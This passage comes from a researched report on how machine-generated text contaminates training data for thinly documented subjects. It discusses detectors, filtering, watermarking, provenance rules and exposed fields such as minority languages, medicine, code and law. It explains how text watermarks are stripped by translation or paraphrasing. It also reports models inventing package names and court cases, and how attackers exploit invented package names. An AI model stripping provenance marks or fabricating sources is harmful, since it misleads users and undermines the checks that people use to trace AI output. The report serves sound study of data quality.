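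The filter could still change which value a model learns. Before filtering, there are four true mentions of the setting and about 32 false ones. A detector that catches 90% of generated pages leaves about three false mentions, so the share of true mentions rises from 11% to more than half. Krestnikov's models usually preferred a consistent false rule only when it was in the majority.

Choosing a safe threshold is difficult with so few documents. Ozaman set thresholds using 391 human passages and calculated that a nominal false-positive rate of 1% could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. If a detector flagged none of the controller's 56 authentic documents, its true false-positive rate on similar documents could still be about 5%.

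### Screening a whole corpus

A developer could instead look for signs of generated text in a large group of documents. Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to do this using three statistics:

- Lexical diversity, the variety of words in the text, which tends to fall when models write it.
- The frequency of rare word sequences, which generated text tends to contain less often.
- The disagreement between three small language models about how predictable each document is, which tends to be lower for generated text.

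SynthSentry compares these statistics with those of a clean reference sample. If f is the list of three values, μ their average in clean text and Σ a table of how they vary together, the score is

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The combined measure is a distance from normal clean text that accounts for how much each statistic usually varies and avoids counting related changes twice. In the main test, it tracked the amount of contamination slightly less well than lexical diversity alone (a rank correlation of 0.930 against 0.969). The contamination consisted of repetitive sentences that the researchers had written themselves, which probably made it unusually easy to spot from vocabulary.

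SynthSentry raised false alarms on formulaic writing. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text, it wrongly flagged 21% of legal and clinical text and 8% of computer code. Setting the threshold with a separate sample of 100 clean documents lowered the rates to between 4% and 7%. The legal and clinical texts came from templates, so real contracts and medical notes may give different results. Each subject also needed 115 clean documents for setup, about twice as many as the controller has after eight years.

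Myakala and colleagues then tested whether removing suspicious text would help a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts into a small collection that was 70% contaminated, divided the collection into 37 groups, and fine-tuned a small model after removing different shares of the groups. Without filtering, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other. Removing up to 60% of the groups did not improve recall. Removing 75% reduced it to six and five facts, respectively, because the filter was now deleting documents that contained the facts.

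So contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy that filtering could repair. This is only weak evidence that contamination is harmless, because the model saw the few short documents often enough to memorise the facts anyway. The finding that removing too much text does harm applies more readily to sparse domains, where a few deletions can remove a fact completely.

### Weighting documents instead of deleting them

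A developer does not have to choose between keeping and deleting a document. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025), the researchers used a detector to decide how often to train on each text. If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a text is generated, its weight is proportional to

(1 − q)^b

where b is at least 1, and a larger value widens the gap between trusted and suspicious texts. They then drew a training set one and a half times the size of the original collection, allowing any text to appear up to ten times.

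Drayson and colleagues tested this method over nine rounds of training on mixtures of Wikipedia text and model output. Their two models, with 117 million and 360 million parameters, ended with perplexities 1.5% to 26% lower than when they trained on the full mixtures. With equal amounts of human and generated text, the method also did better than training on the human text alone, though resampling produced larger training sets, which may have helped. The detector was only 86% accurate on text from unfamiliar sources.

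For the controller, giving suspect documents a low weight is less drastic than deleting them, and documents that clearly look human would appear more often in training. But because the documents are drawn at random, a text of average weight in a large collection has about a 22% chance of never appearing in the training set, even if the detector does not suspect it. A developer could fix this by including every document once before drawing the extra copies. Drayson and colleagues measured general prediction and writing quality, so their results don't show whether the method preserves rare facts.

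### Quality filters and deduplication

Developers already filter for quality, but many of their filters reward features that generated text usually has. *TBDFiltering* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring web pages with a language model, and the prompt gives 40% of the weight to grammar, clarity and coherent structure. A fluent page with the wrong controller setting would score well on all three, while a badly scanned manual might not.

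Some classifiers may favour generated text more directly. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a filter from DCLM, a data project for language models, that was trained with model-written instructions and answers as examples of good text and web text as examples of bad text. Such a filter could favour a chatbot's style, but the description does not include a measurement of how many generated web pages it keeps.

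Simpler rules mainly remove repetitive text. One rule, described by He and Govindan, drops a page if its most common two-word sequence accounts for more than 20% of the characters. This would catch badly degenerated text, but few pages by current models are that repetitive. Because a punctuation rule was removing many valid pages, He and Govindan relaxed it. Such a rule could also discard a manual's fault tables.

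Removing near-copies does little against generated pages that differ in wording. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, generated YouTube comments with several models and gave them different aspects of each video to discuss. The comments were more varied than a single model's and remained usable as training data after the kind of cleaning developers apply before pretraining. This result makes it doubtful that ordinary cleaning will remove most generated text, although the study tested comments rather than product pages.

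### Filtering by accuracy

Even a perfect detector would only identify whether a person or a model wrote a page. A filter based on it would delete a correct explanation that a model wrote from the manual and keep an engineer's note that repeats the wrong setting from a dealer's website. Similarly, the filter that He, Xiang and colleagues used on X-ray reports tested whether they resembled real reports, not whether they were accurate.

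Removing all generated text would lose some gains in model performance, because even large amounts of it can be useful for training. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that models improved when their training text was an even mix of ordinary web text and rewritten versions of discarded low-quality pages. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), correcting and clarifying programs worked better than selecting them by a quality score, but took 22% more computing.

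A computer can test a program by running it, but checking a controller's setting requires the manual, the machine or someone who knows the machine well. A language model could compare each page with the manual, but only after someone had found the manual and confirmed that no later bulletin had changed the value.

An expert who spent ten minutes on each of the 216 documents would need 36 hours to check them all. Doing the same for 10,000 obscure products would take about 200 working years. The expert could save time by checking only the roughly 36 pages that mention the loss-of-contact setting, or by reviewing only the documents a detector flags, before they are deleted. With a 20% false-positive rate, the expert would have to review about 155 flagged documents to rescue 11 authentic ones. Listing the 56 authentic documents and exempting them from the filter would probably be quicker.

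## Recording where text came from

A detector has to guess a page's origin from its wording. A developer could instead rely on a record or mark made when the page was written or published. The simplest such record is a date.

### Archives from before ChatGPT

If the Internet Archive or Common Crawl saved a copy of a page before November 2022, ChatGPT can't have written the text in that copy. This is stronger evidence than a detector's score, but it doesn't prove that a person wrote the page, because GPT-3 and simpler software were already producing web text. An early date also isn't evidence that the page is accurate. For example, the faulty scans behind the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" were made before ChatGPT existed.

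The date must also be that of the saved copy, because an old web address may now show new text, as happened on the sites that He and Govindan saw switch to generated writing. Dates printed on pages are even less reliable than the age of the address, because a publisher can type in any date.

The first archived copy of an obscure document may be decades newer than the document itself. A manual printed in 1985 and first scanned in 2024 would look recent, and a rule that kept only text archived before ChatGPT's release would discard it. The Internet Archive also saves more pages than it used to, which Dolezal and colleagues had to allow for in their sampling.

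Suppose thirty of the controller's forty documents were in an archive by November 2022. A developer who trained only on that archive would miss the other ten and, after eight years, the sixteen authentic documents that had appeared since. One of the missing documents might be a bulletin that corrects the manual. A frozen corpus also can't include later discoveries, such as how the controller behaves with new network equipment. Keeping the whole archive and checking newer documents individually makes more sense.

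### How a green list marks text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In the best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software does the following for each new token:

1. It puts the previous token through a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ.
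3. It adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.

The lists change with every token, so readers don't see the same words favoured throughout the text. *WaterJudge* (2024) points out that anyone with the hash function and the software that divides text into tokens can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without access to the model.

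The test compares that count, G, with the number expected by chance in a text of T tokens. In the notation used here, the formula in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If each word is one token and γ is 0.5, a 200-word passage should contain about 100 green words by chance. If it contains 130, z is 30/√50, or about 4.2. Only about one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high, assuming each word independently had an even chance of being green.

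Being able to calculate the false-positive rate in advance is a big advantage in a sparse domain. If the calculation held, screening the controller's 56 authentic documents after eight years would carry less than a 0.1% chance of wrongly discarding even one. By contrast, a content detector's error rate on old manuals is unknown until someone tests it on them.

The calculation is somewhat optimistic, however. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-score is an approximation and produces more false positives than expected. Repetition can also distort the result. If the same two words appear together fifty times in a fault table, the second word is green either every time or never, so the fifty occurrences provide only one independent result. *TextSeal* (2026), which tests for watermark traces in trained models, counts each combination only once.

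Longer texts give much clearer results. The table is for text in which 65% of the words are green, as in the example. The last column shows the effect of replacing one word in five at random. Each replacement disrupts two checks, because the new word also changes the lists for the word after it.

| Length in words | z, unedited | z, one word in five replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
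| 800 | 8.5 | 5.4 |

An 800-word troubleshooting guide would therefore still be easy to identify after moderate editing, but a short parts listing might be impossible to identify even unedited.

The bonus can also introduce errors. Suppose a model gives the correct setting a 99% probability and a wrong one 1%, and only the wrong one is green. A bonus of δ = 2 raises the wrong setting's probability to about 7%. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that a larger bonus makes the watermark more robust but the text worse.

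### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in Nature in 2024, draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities, then picks one through a knockout tournament decided by a secret key and the preceding words. It doesn't favour a fixed list of words. The watermark changes only the source of the randomness, so the model should choose each word about as often as before. Google tested the method on some of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Claude uses a version of this method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

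The watermark works only where the model can choose between acceptable words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word. A parameter table offers few such choices, so it would carry a weaker watermark than a page of general advice.

If an engineer asks Claude to correct only the grammar of a service note, nearly all the words remain the engineer's, and the watermark may be too faint to detect. A developer who removes watermarked pages would probably keep that note, which is the right result. But if Claude translates a Japanese manual into English, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though its facts come from the manufacturer. The watermark identifies the model that processed the text but not the source of the facts.

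Translating a marked page with another system replaces the words and so removes the original mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists translation, paraphrasing and heavy editing among the reasons a mark may become undetectable. Raschka, who writes about language models, says someone could also rewrite the text with a model that has no watermark, though the new version might be worse. A parts dealer has little reason to hide the use of a model, so ordinary translation and rewriting are probably bigger problems in the controller's case than deliberate removal.

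### Marking rules in Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The law doesn't prescribe a particular technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance, accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. It requires no watermark for texts of 200 tokens (about 150 words) or fewer. In *The Watermarking Era*, Uuk (2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts.

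According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines fully exempt source code, data labels, messages between machines, and the output of tools that only check grammar or convert a file's format.

Publishers have a separate duty to label generated text visibly if it informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not cover product descriptions, or text that a competent person has properly reviewed and taken responsibility for. A dealer's catalogue page about the controller would therefore probably need no visible label, even if it carried a hidden watermark.

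China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of generated content, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata. A developer who extracts only the main text of a page would lose the hidden label and might lose the visible one.

### Text without a readable mark

Neither EU duty applies to old pages, because the guidelines do not require anyone to label content from before 2 August 2026. If people had been generating twenty pages a year about the controller since ChatGPT's release, about 73 would have appeared by then, more than the forty authentic documents. Some might carry Google's watermark, but most would probably have none.

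New pages may also lack a mark. By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or xAI. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the law if it applies to them. The law firm William Fry notes that the law also covers open-source systems, but that the guidelines only encourage developers of the underlying models to build marking in. People who run a downloadable model normally control the software that selects each word, so they can leave the watermark out.

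A developer also needs a way to check for marks. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered its detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. The code allows such restrictions because watermarks in free-form text are less reliable. Anthropic can presumably look for Claude's mark in pages it collects itself, but other developers cannot routinely do so. Checking for another provider's marks should become easier after 2 February 2027, the deadline that Paul, Weiss gives for making different providers' detectors work together.

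Marking only some of the generated text would still delay the problem. If half of the controller's twenty new generated pages each year carried a readable mark and a developer removed every marked page, the remaining ten a year would take 40/(10 − 2) = 5 years to equal the authentic documents in number, instead of 2.2.

### Traces in later models

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* calls watermarked text "radioactive" because a model fine-tuned on it can pick up a slight preference for the marked word choices. A developer could test for this preference after training to detect contamination. *TextSeal* reports the same preference in models trained on watermarked worked solutions from another model. Those models improved on a mathematics test by about as much as models trained on unmarked solutions, so the watermark did not noticeably interfere with learning.

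According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), how easily someone can detect the trace of watermarked text in a model depends on factors including the strength of the watermark, the share of the training text that is marked and the size of the model. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that the test takes about 1,000 questions if an outsider can only send questions to the model.

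This could reveal that a model had been trained on a lot of Claude's writing. It is very unlikely to detect twenty pages about a controller among trillions of tokens, and a positive result would not identify the pages or show whether they were wrong.

### Signed records

Publishers could vouch for authentic text instead of marking generated text. Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to circumvent and suggest using cryptography to verify human authorship. C2PA, an open standard for signed provenance records, could be a basis for this. A publisher's software calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character in the file has changed.

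C2PA works best for files. Anthropic attaches C2PA records to images and other supported files that Claude produces, while ordinary text gets only a watermark. Taking a screenshot or converting a file to another format can remove the record. Preparing a training corpus usually removes it too, because developers extract the words and discard the file. To preserve the provenance information, they would have to check the signature first and save the result with the text.

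The controller's manufacturer, or the company that now owns it, could sign a scan of the old manual today. The signature would show who vouched for the scan, but not that every value in it was right. A parts dealer can also sign a page, so developers would still need to decide whose signatures to trust.

### Source labels during training

A developer who knows where a document came from can give that information to the model. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, labelling the useful text greatly reduced the harm from junk. Later researchers have tried a similar method on real web text, using page addresses as labels.

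*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a procedure in which each document begins with its web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training. The final 10% uses documents without addresses, so that the model also works when a user's question doesn't include one.

The labels can make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens did as well across nine tests as an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores could also help if they were detailed enough, but broad categories did not. Combining the detailed scores with web addresses brought no further gain.

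It is less clear whether a label helps when the trusted source has only a few documents. If the only scan of the controller's manual is on a retired engineer's website, the model sees that address once or twice and has little chance to learn that its contents are reliable. If a library hosted ten thousand scanned manuals at one address, including the controller's, the model would have far more to learn from, and the label might then help it learn from the controller's manual. None of these experiments tested this, and all the web-address results concern general performance rather than rare facts.

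Labels also don't determine which value the model will give when sources conflict. It might learn to associate the manual's address with one value for the loss-of-contact setting and the dealers' addresses with another. A technician's question would normally include neither address, so the model could still give the dealers' value because it is more common. Naming the manual in the question might help, but only if the model had learned to associate the manual with its value.

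### Tracing an answer to its training text

Tracing tools start from an answer and work backward. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches the training text of its Olmo models for long word-for-word matches with a model's output. If an answer about the controller repeated a sentence from a dealer's page, a technician could see where the sentence appeared and look for a better source.

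A match between a model's answer and a page in its training text does not prove that the model learned the value from that page. The same sentence may appear on many pages, and the model might have given the same answer without any of them. Short values are even harder to trace, since a phrase like "ten seconds" appears in many documents about other things. Most developers also keep their training text private, so outsiders can't search it.

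Tracing is probably more useful for repairing a corpus than for checking individual answers. A developer who learned that a model was giving the wrong setting could search for the controller's name and the value and find the pages responsible in minutes. But someone with the manual would have to notice the error first.

### A hand-kept list for forty documents

With only forty documents, people can do by hand what none of these systems does reliably. An engineer who knows the controller could list the authentic documents, recording each one's title, number and date, a fingerprint of its best scan, and any later document that corrects it. The fingerprint would identify exact copies of that scan, but not a new scan of the same pages.

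At half an hour per document, the list would take about 20 hours, plus an hour a year for the two new documents. The same work for 10,000 products would take 200,000 hours, or about 110 working years. Listing only each product's manual and latest corrections, at an hour per product, would take between five and six working years.

Developers could also pay publishers or specialists for curated collections, which may include documents that have never been on the open web. The people compiling them could keep the table-heavy manuals that automatic filters discard. But collections can repeat their sources' errors, and old manuals may raise copyright problems, especially if the manufacturer no longer exists and nobody knows who owns the rights.

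The benefit depends on how people use the list. Repeating the listed documents in training may not be enough for a model to learn the setting. Searching the forty documents first whenever someone asks about the controller would probably help more, because the model could then read the value directly. A developer could also have a model write varied explanations from the listed documents and add those to the training text.

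A large AI developer has little commercial reason to do this for one discontinued controller. The plants that still use it have much more to gain, since a wrong setting could damage equipment or stop production, and they could share the cost of a 20-hour job. They also employ some of the few people who can tell an original bulletin from a dealer's retyped copy. As those people retire, compiling the list will get harder.

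## Which fields are most exposed

A few plants still have a reason to pay for a hand-kept list of the controller's documents. In other thinly documented fields, nobody may have such a reason, or generated pages may be arriving much faster than twenty a year. Five tests help to separate the badly exposed fields from the rest:

1. How little authoritative text is openly available. The fewer documents there are, the fewer generated pages it takes to outnumber them.
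2. How strong the incentive is to publish generated text. People may want advertising revenue, book sales, professional credit or a full catalogue.
3. How hard an error is to check. Running a program takes seconds, but judging advice on a rare disease may take a specialist.
4. Whether curated sources exist off the web, such as printed manuals, library collections and paid databases, which developers could scan or license.
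5. How much harm an error does.

The first two tests indicate whether generated text is likely to make up most of the writing about a field, and the next two indicate whether anyone could correct the result. If nobody publishes generated text about a field, contamination cannot harm it, although models may still have learned very little about it.

The controller does badly on the first test. It does a little better on the third than it seems to, because a technician could find the true loss-of-contact setting by unplugging the network cable and timing the outputs, though only on a spare unit or a stopped machine. Paper manuals probably survive in some of the plants, which helps on the fourth test. The result of the second test is the most uncertain, because it depends on how many parts dealers generate a page for every item they sell.

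### Minority languages

Some of the most direct evidence comes from small languages, because researchers have examined their training text. On 12 September 2025, a member of the Language Committee, which oversees Wikipedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close the edition in Greenlandic, a language with roughly 60,000 speakers. According to the statement in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, most of the edition's articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-generated text, first from experimental translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate, was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

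Generated text was only one of the Greenlandic Wikipedia's problems. Over two decades, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed, and the edition had hardly grown in five years. A more active community might have coped with the same amount of nonsense, but a single active administrator with academic expertise in Greenlandic had to find and delete it. English Wikipedia has enough editors to make and enforce rules, and in March 2026 they banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except for copyediting and translation.

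The closure stops new errors from appearing in the Greenlandic edition, but a developer who uses an older copy of Wikipedia will still collect the existing ones.

In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) measured contamination in the Yiddish part of mC4, a training corpus of filtered Common Crawl pages in 101 languages. They looked for web addresses that suggested a page was one of many automatic translations of the same site, ran a second language-identification program, and checked hundreds of domains and sample pages by hand.

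| Content of pages labelled Yiddish | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine translations | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew mistaken for Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The corpus contained at least seven machine-translated pages for about every ten from known Yiddish sources, and some translations may have gone unnoticed. Hebrew pages, which had nothing to do with generated text, were nearly as large a problem. The corpus predates ChatGPT, so the balance today could be quite different.

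Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found similar contamination across many languages. They took 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, collected from the web between 2017 and 2020, and grouped them into sets of translations. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten languages with the least.

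Translations were worse for sentences that appeared in more languages. An automatic quality score averaged 68.3 for sentences in eight or more languages, compared with 74.5 for sentences in two. Thompson and colleagues conclude that software produced most of the mass translations, and that these make up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. The second conclusion is less certain for the smallest languages, because the researchers had no total sentence counts for 36 of the 90 languages.

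Much of the original material was poor before anyone translated it. Opinion and conversation made up 22.5% of a sample of English sentences with a translation in one other language, but 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more languages. The researchers searched for some of these sentences and found that most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners, and were probably published for advertising revenue. A small language can therefore gain a lot of text, little of it about its speakers' own lives or work.

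On average, though, generated text is less common outside English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, about half the share for English pages. The gap has grown from less than one percentage point in early 2023, and it remains when they compare pages of similar length on similar kinds of site.

This is some evidence against the idea that smaller languages always fare worse. But the figure combines every language except English, so it mainly reflects the large ones, and it could stay low even if most pages in one small language were machine translations. It may also exclude some of those translations. One of the two detectors caught only 15.1% of generated text in a multilingual test, so Visokay and colleagues relied on the other for pages without English.

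### Wikipedia in smaller languages

Developers often treat Wikipedia as a high-quality source, so automatically generated articles matter more there than they would on an ordinary website. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025) reports that more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated. In the Egyptian Arabic edition, one user generated over a million articles of disputed quality.

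Automatically generated articles can be accurate. The first Wikipedia bot wrote about American places using census results, which is closer to restating an authoritative document than to writing from what a model learned in training. A Wikipedia edition could have a million such articles that were dull and repetitive but mostly correct.

The share also depends on which articles someone samples. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) describes an audit of 889 articles on selected concepts. The audit flagged articles that were made with Wikipedia's translation tool or that bots had created or mostly edited. These made up 41.5% of the Swahili articles (44 of 106) but 13% of the Vietnamese ones, far below the share that Reeves and Simperl report for the whole Vietnamese edition. The difference is probably because bots write mainly about minor subjects, while people write about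 the widely known concepts in the audit. The Swahili figure includes translations that a person may have checked carefully.

Paid AI translation can add errors to Wikipedia even where volunteers are active. Holwerda (2026), in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that editors had restricted several contributors who were being paid to translate articles with AI and whose translations had introduced errors. Holwerda, who worked as a translator for more than 15 years, is scathing about the practice, but the report does not establish how common such errors are.

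Detection software is of limited help to the remaining volunteers. *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese on the kinds of writing for which Wikipedia editors might use a model. Trained detectors were right 78% of the time on average, and those that needed no training 58%, which is not much better than guessing. Yemanberhan and colleagues found that machine translations are also hard to detect.

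### Whether collapse hits small communities first

Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will reach low-resource communities sooner than others. Their main reason is economic. They expect the amount of generated text in a language to follow its number of speakers, because almost anyone can use a chatbot, while the amount of human-written text depends more on money, schooling and publishing. A poor community would then produce less generated text than a rich one, but a larger share of its text would be generated.

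They also expect recovery to take more data. In their simplified model, cutting a model's error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, and a hundred times as much if 10% is synthetic. A community that can barely collect the first batch of real text is unlikely to be able to collect the rest. Some communities may even generate text on purpose to keep their language's share of the training mixture from shrinking.

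Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment adds little support, and they call the result preliminary. They measured how well GPT-2 predicted sentences in several languages, then added generated samples and saw the languages become more alike. The changes were largest for Swedish and Polish, which have substantial literatures. GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English, so its difficulty with a language is a poor measure of how much text exists in that language.

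They also discuss several alternative views:

- Models may stabilise after a few rounds if enough real data remains, and the worst results come from small datasets.
- Unequal access to money and technology may be the real problem, with collapse only a symptom of it.
- Repeated learning can make human languages more regular and easier to learn. There are many ways to be wrong, so false statements might fade while true ones reinforce one another.
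- People normally choose the language in which a chatbot writes. A rare language will therefore not vanish from a model's output as it could if the model picked languages at random.

The last objection seems strong against the claim that a whole language will disappear, but it does not rule out the loss of unusual words and constructions within the language. The third objection assumes that errors are scattered. If most pages in a small language come from one translation program, the same mistakes will recur, and a model could learn them as normal usage.

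Jarvis and colleagues object that the more reassuring forecasts assume plenty of data, which many communities lack. The objection is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion depend on how much genuine text each language has and whether developers use it. The evidence for Yiddish is encouraging. Katz and colleagues built a corpus of 915 million words, 79% of them from about 12,000 digitised books at the Yiddish Book Center. They used it to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model, which took about 207 hours on one graphics processor.

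The resulting model beat open models of similar size on a broad set of Yiddish tasks, and it wrote more natural Yiddish, with fewer German-sounding forms. The improvement could come from having more text as well as cleaner text, so it does not measure the harm from machine translation. But it does indicate that a language with little text on the web can have plenty in a library. The remedy also relied on a research agreement with the centre and on software that could read printed Yiddish. A language with little printed literature would not have this source of text.

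Some of the smallest languages have not yet been subject to mass translation because no translation tool supports them. Thompson and colleagues would not expect their findings to apply to these languages, which are thinly documented but attract little generated text. The amount of generated text could grow quickly once a popular tool adds them.

### Rare diseases and medical subspecialties

In the European Union, a disease is rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, counted 6,172 rare diseases in Orphanet, a European reference database. Of the diseases whose prevalence they could analyse, 84.5% affected fewer than one person in a million. The published literature on such a disease may be little more than a few case reports.

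Researchers have measured model errors here, including the missed diagnoses that Badhe and colleagues describe. Contamination is much less certain. In the study by He and colleagues, small models lost medical terms after being deliberately trained on generated records, and bixonimania reached chatbots because a researcher planted it. Researchers have measured the share of generated text in medical journals for broad specialties, but not for individual diseases.

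An error about a rare disease could cause severe harm, and a patient may have nobody nearby who can spot the mistake. But rare diseases have better protected sources than most thinly documented fields. GeneReviews, for example, publishes free, peer-reviewed chapters by specialists on inherited conditions. A chatbot that consulted such a source first would avoid many generated pages. A genetic test can also confirm some diagnoses, though it can't show whether treatment advice is sound.

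### Little-used programming languages and old hardware

Models make more mistakes in programming languages with less code to learn from. Li and colleagues (*StarCoder*, 2023) tested an openly available model on the same problems in many languages. The model solved about 30% in Python but about 12% in Racket, a language used mainly in teaching and research. Current models are far better, so the size of this gap is out of date. The languages also differ in ways other than popularity, so scarcity of code may not explain the whole gap.

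A computer can check much of this work, which makes generated code useful as well as risky. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano and colleagues (2024) had a model translate Python functions into languages such as Racket and OCaml. They kept only the translations that passed tests, and models trained on them improved. Unlike the compilation check used by Song and colleagues, the tests rejected programs that ran but gave wrong answers.

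Invented package names are a harder problem to fix. Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made software, from public registries. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

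When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented package name, 43% of the names came up in all ten attempts. Asking again would therefore not expose these errors. An attacker could also register a package under a name that models often invent and put malicious code in it. Checking whether the package exists would then wrongly reassure the programmer.

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher at Lasso, tried a harmless version of this by registering an empty package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had been inventing. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. In 2024 he reported that installation instructions from Alibaba researchers recommended it. The error was then in documentation that other people would read and later models might be trained on. It is unclear whether the researchers got the name from a chatbot.

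The supply of human answers is also shrinking. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. This lowers *a*, the number of new authentic documents each year, in the crossover formula. The fall was larger for widely used programming languages, so small ones may have lost less of their already limited discussion.

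Old hardware is less protected than code against errors in generated text, because testing a machine may mean stopping production. But it is only an inference that industrial controllers are exposed, and most discontinued products may attract little generated text.

### Herbal and foraging guides

Foraging guides are highly exposed. Publishers can generate a book cheaply and sell it under an invented author's name, most buyers cannot check the contents, and mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can kill. In 2023 the Guardian reported that samples from four foraging books on Amazon had each scored 100% on Originality.ai's detector for AI-generated text.

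Originality.ai later scanned 558 books published in Amazon's herbal remedies category between January and September 2025, and concluded that 82% were probably AI-written. The company sells the detector it used, so it benefits from alarming results, and the detector wrongly flags human writing more often than some rivals do. But false positives alone would not explain so high a share. If the detector caught every generated book and wrongly flagged 30% of human ones, the true share would be (0.82 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 74%.

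The figure covers new titles rather than sales. It is also weak evidence about later models, because the text of a paid book does not automatically end up in a web crawl. Product descriptions and free previews may end up in one, and a developer who buys book collections could obtain the full text. The risk to readers who trust such books is currently better established than the risk to future models.

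Good sources for identifying plants and mushrooms exist, but many are field guides that people must buy. A developer could license some of them, and members of botanical gardens and mycological societies could check a sample of a model's answers. Even with a perfect guide, it would be unsafe to identify a mushroom from a vague description.

### Law

Language models have made up many court cases. In June 2023, the federal judge in *Mata v. Avianca* in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. A false citation in a filing is usually easy to catch, because the opposing lawyers have good reason to look it up.

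Some errors have reached court decisions. In June 2025, in *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that apparently did not exist. That October, the US federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI in drafting rulings that contained serious errors. Both had already withdrawn the rulings.

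These cases are especially relevant to contamination because court decisions are authoritative, so a filter that accepted text from official court websites would keep a ruling's invented citations. But the legal system corrects its errors more openly than most fields do. Withdrawn rulings attract attention, and anyone who searches for the fictitious cases in *Mata* will find the judge's explanation that they were made up.

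Law as a whole is well documented. Harvard Law School's library has put about 6.7 million American decisions online. But particular courts and doctrines can be thinly documented, and models do worse on them. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models checkable questions about random federal cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, and models were generally less accurate on lower courts than on the Supreme Court. Those models are old, but the pattern is similar for rare facts in other fields. A small jurisdiction whose rulings are not online would be much more exposed than American federal law.

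### Small research literatures

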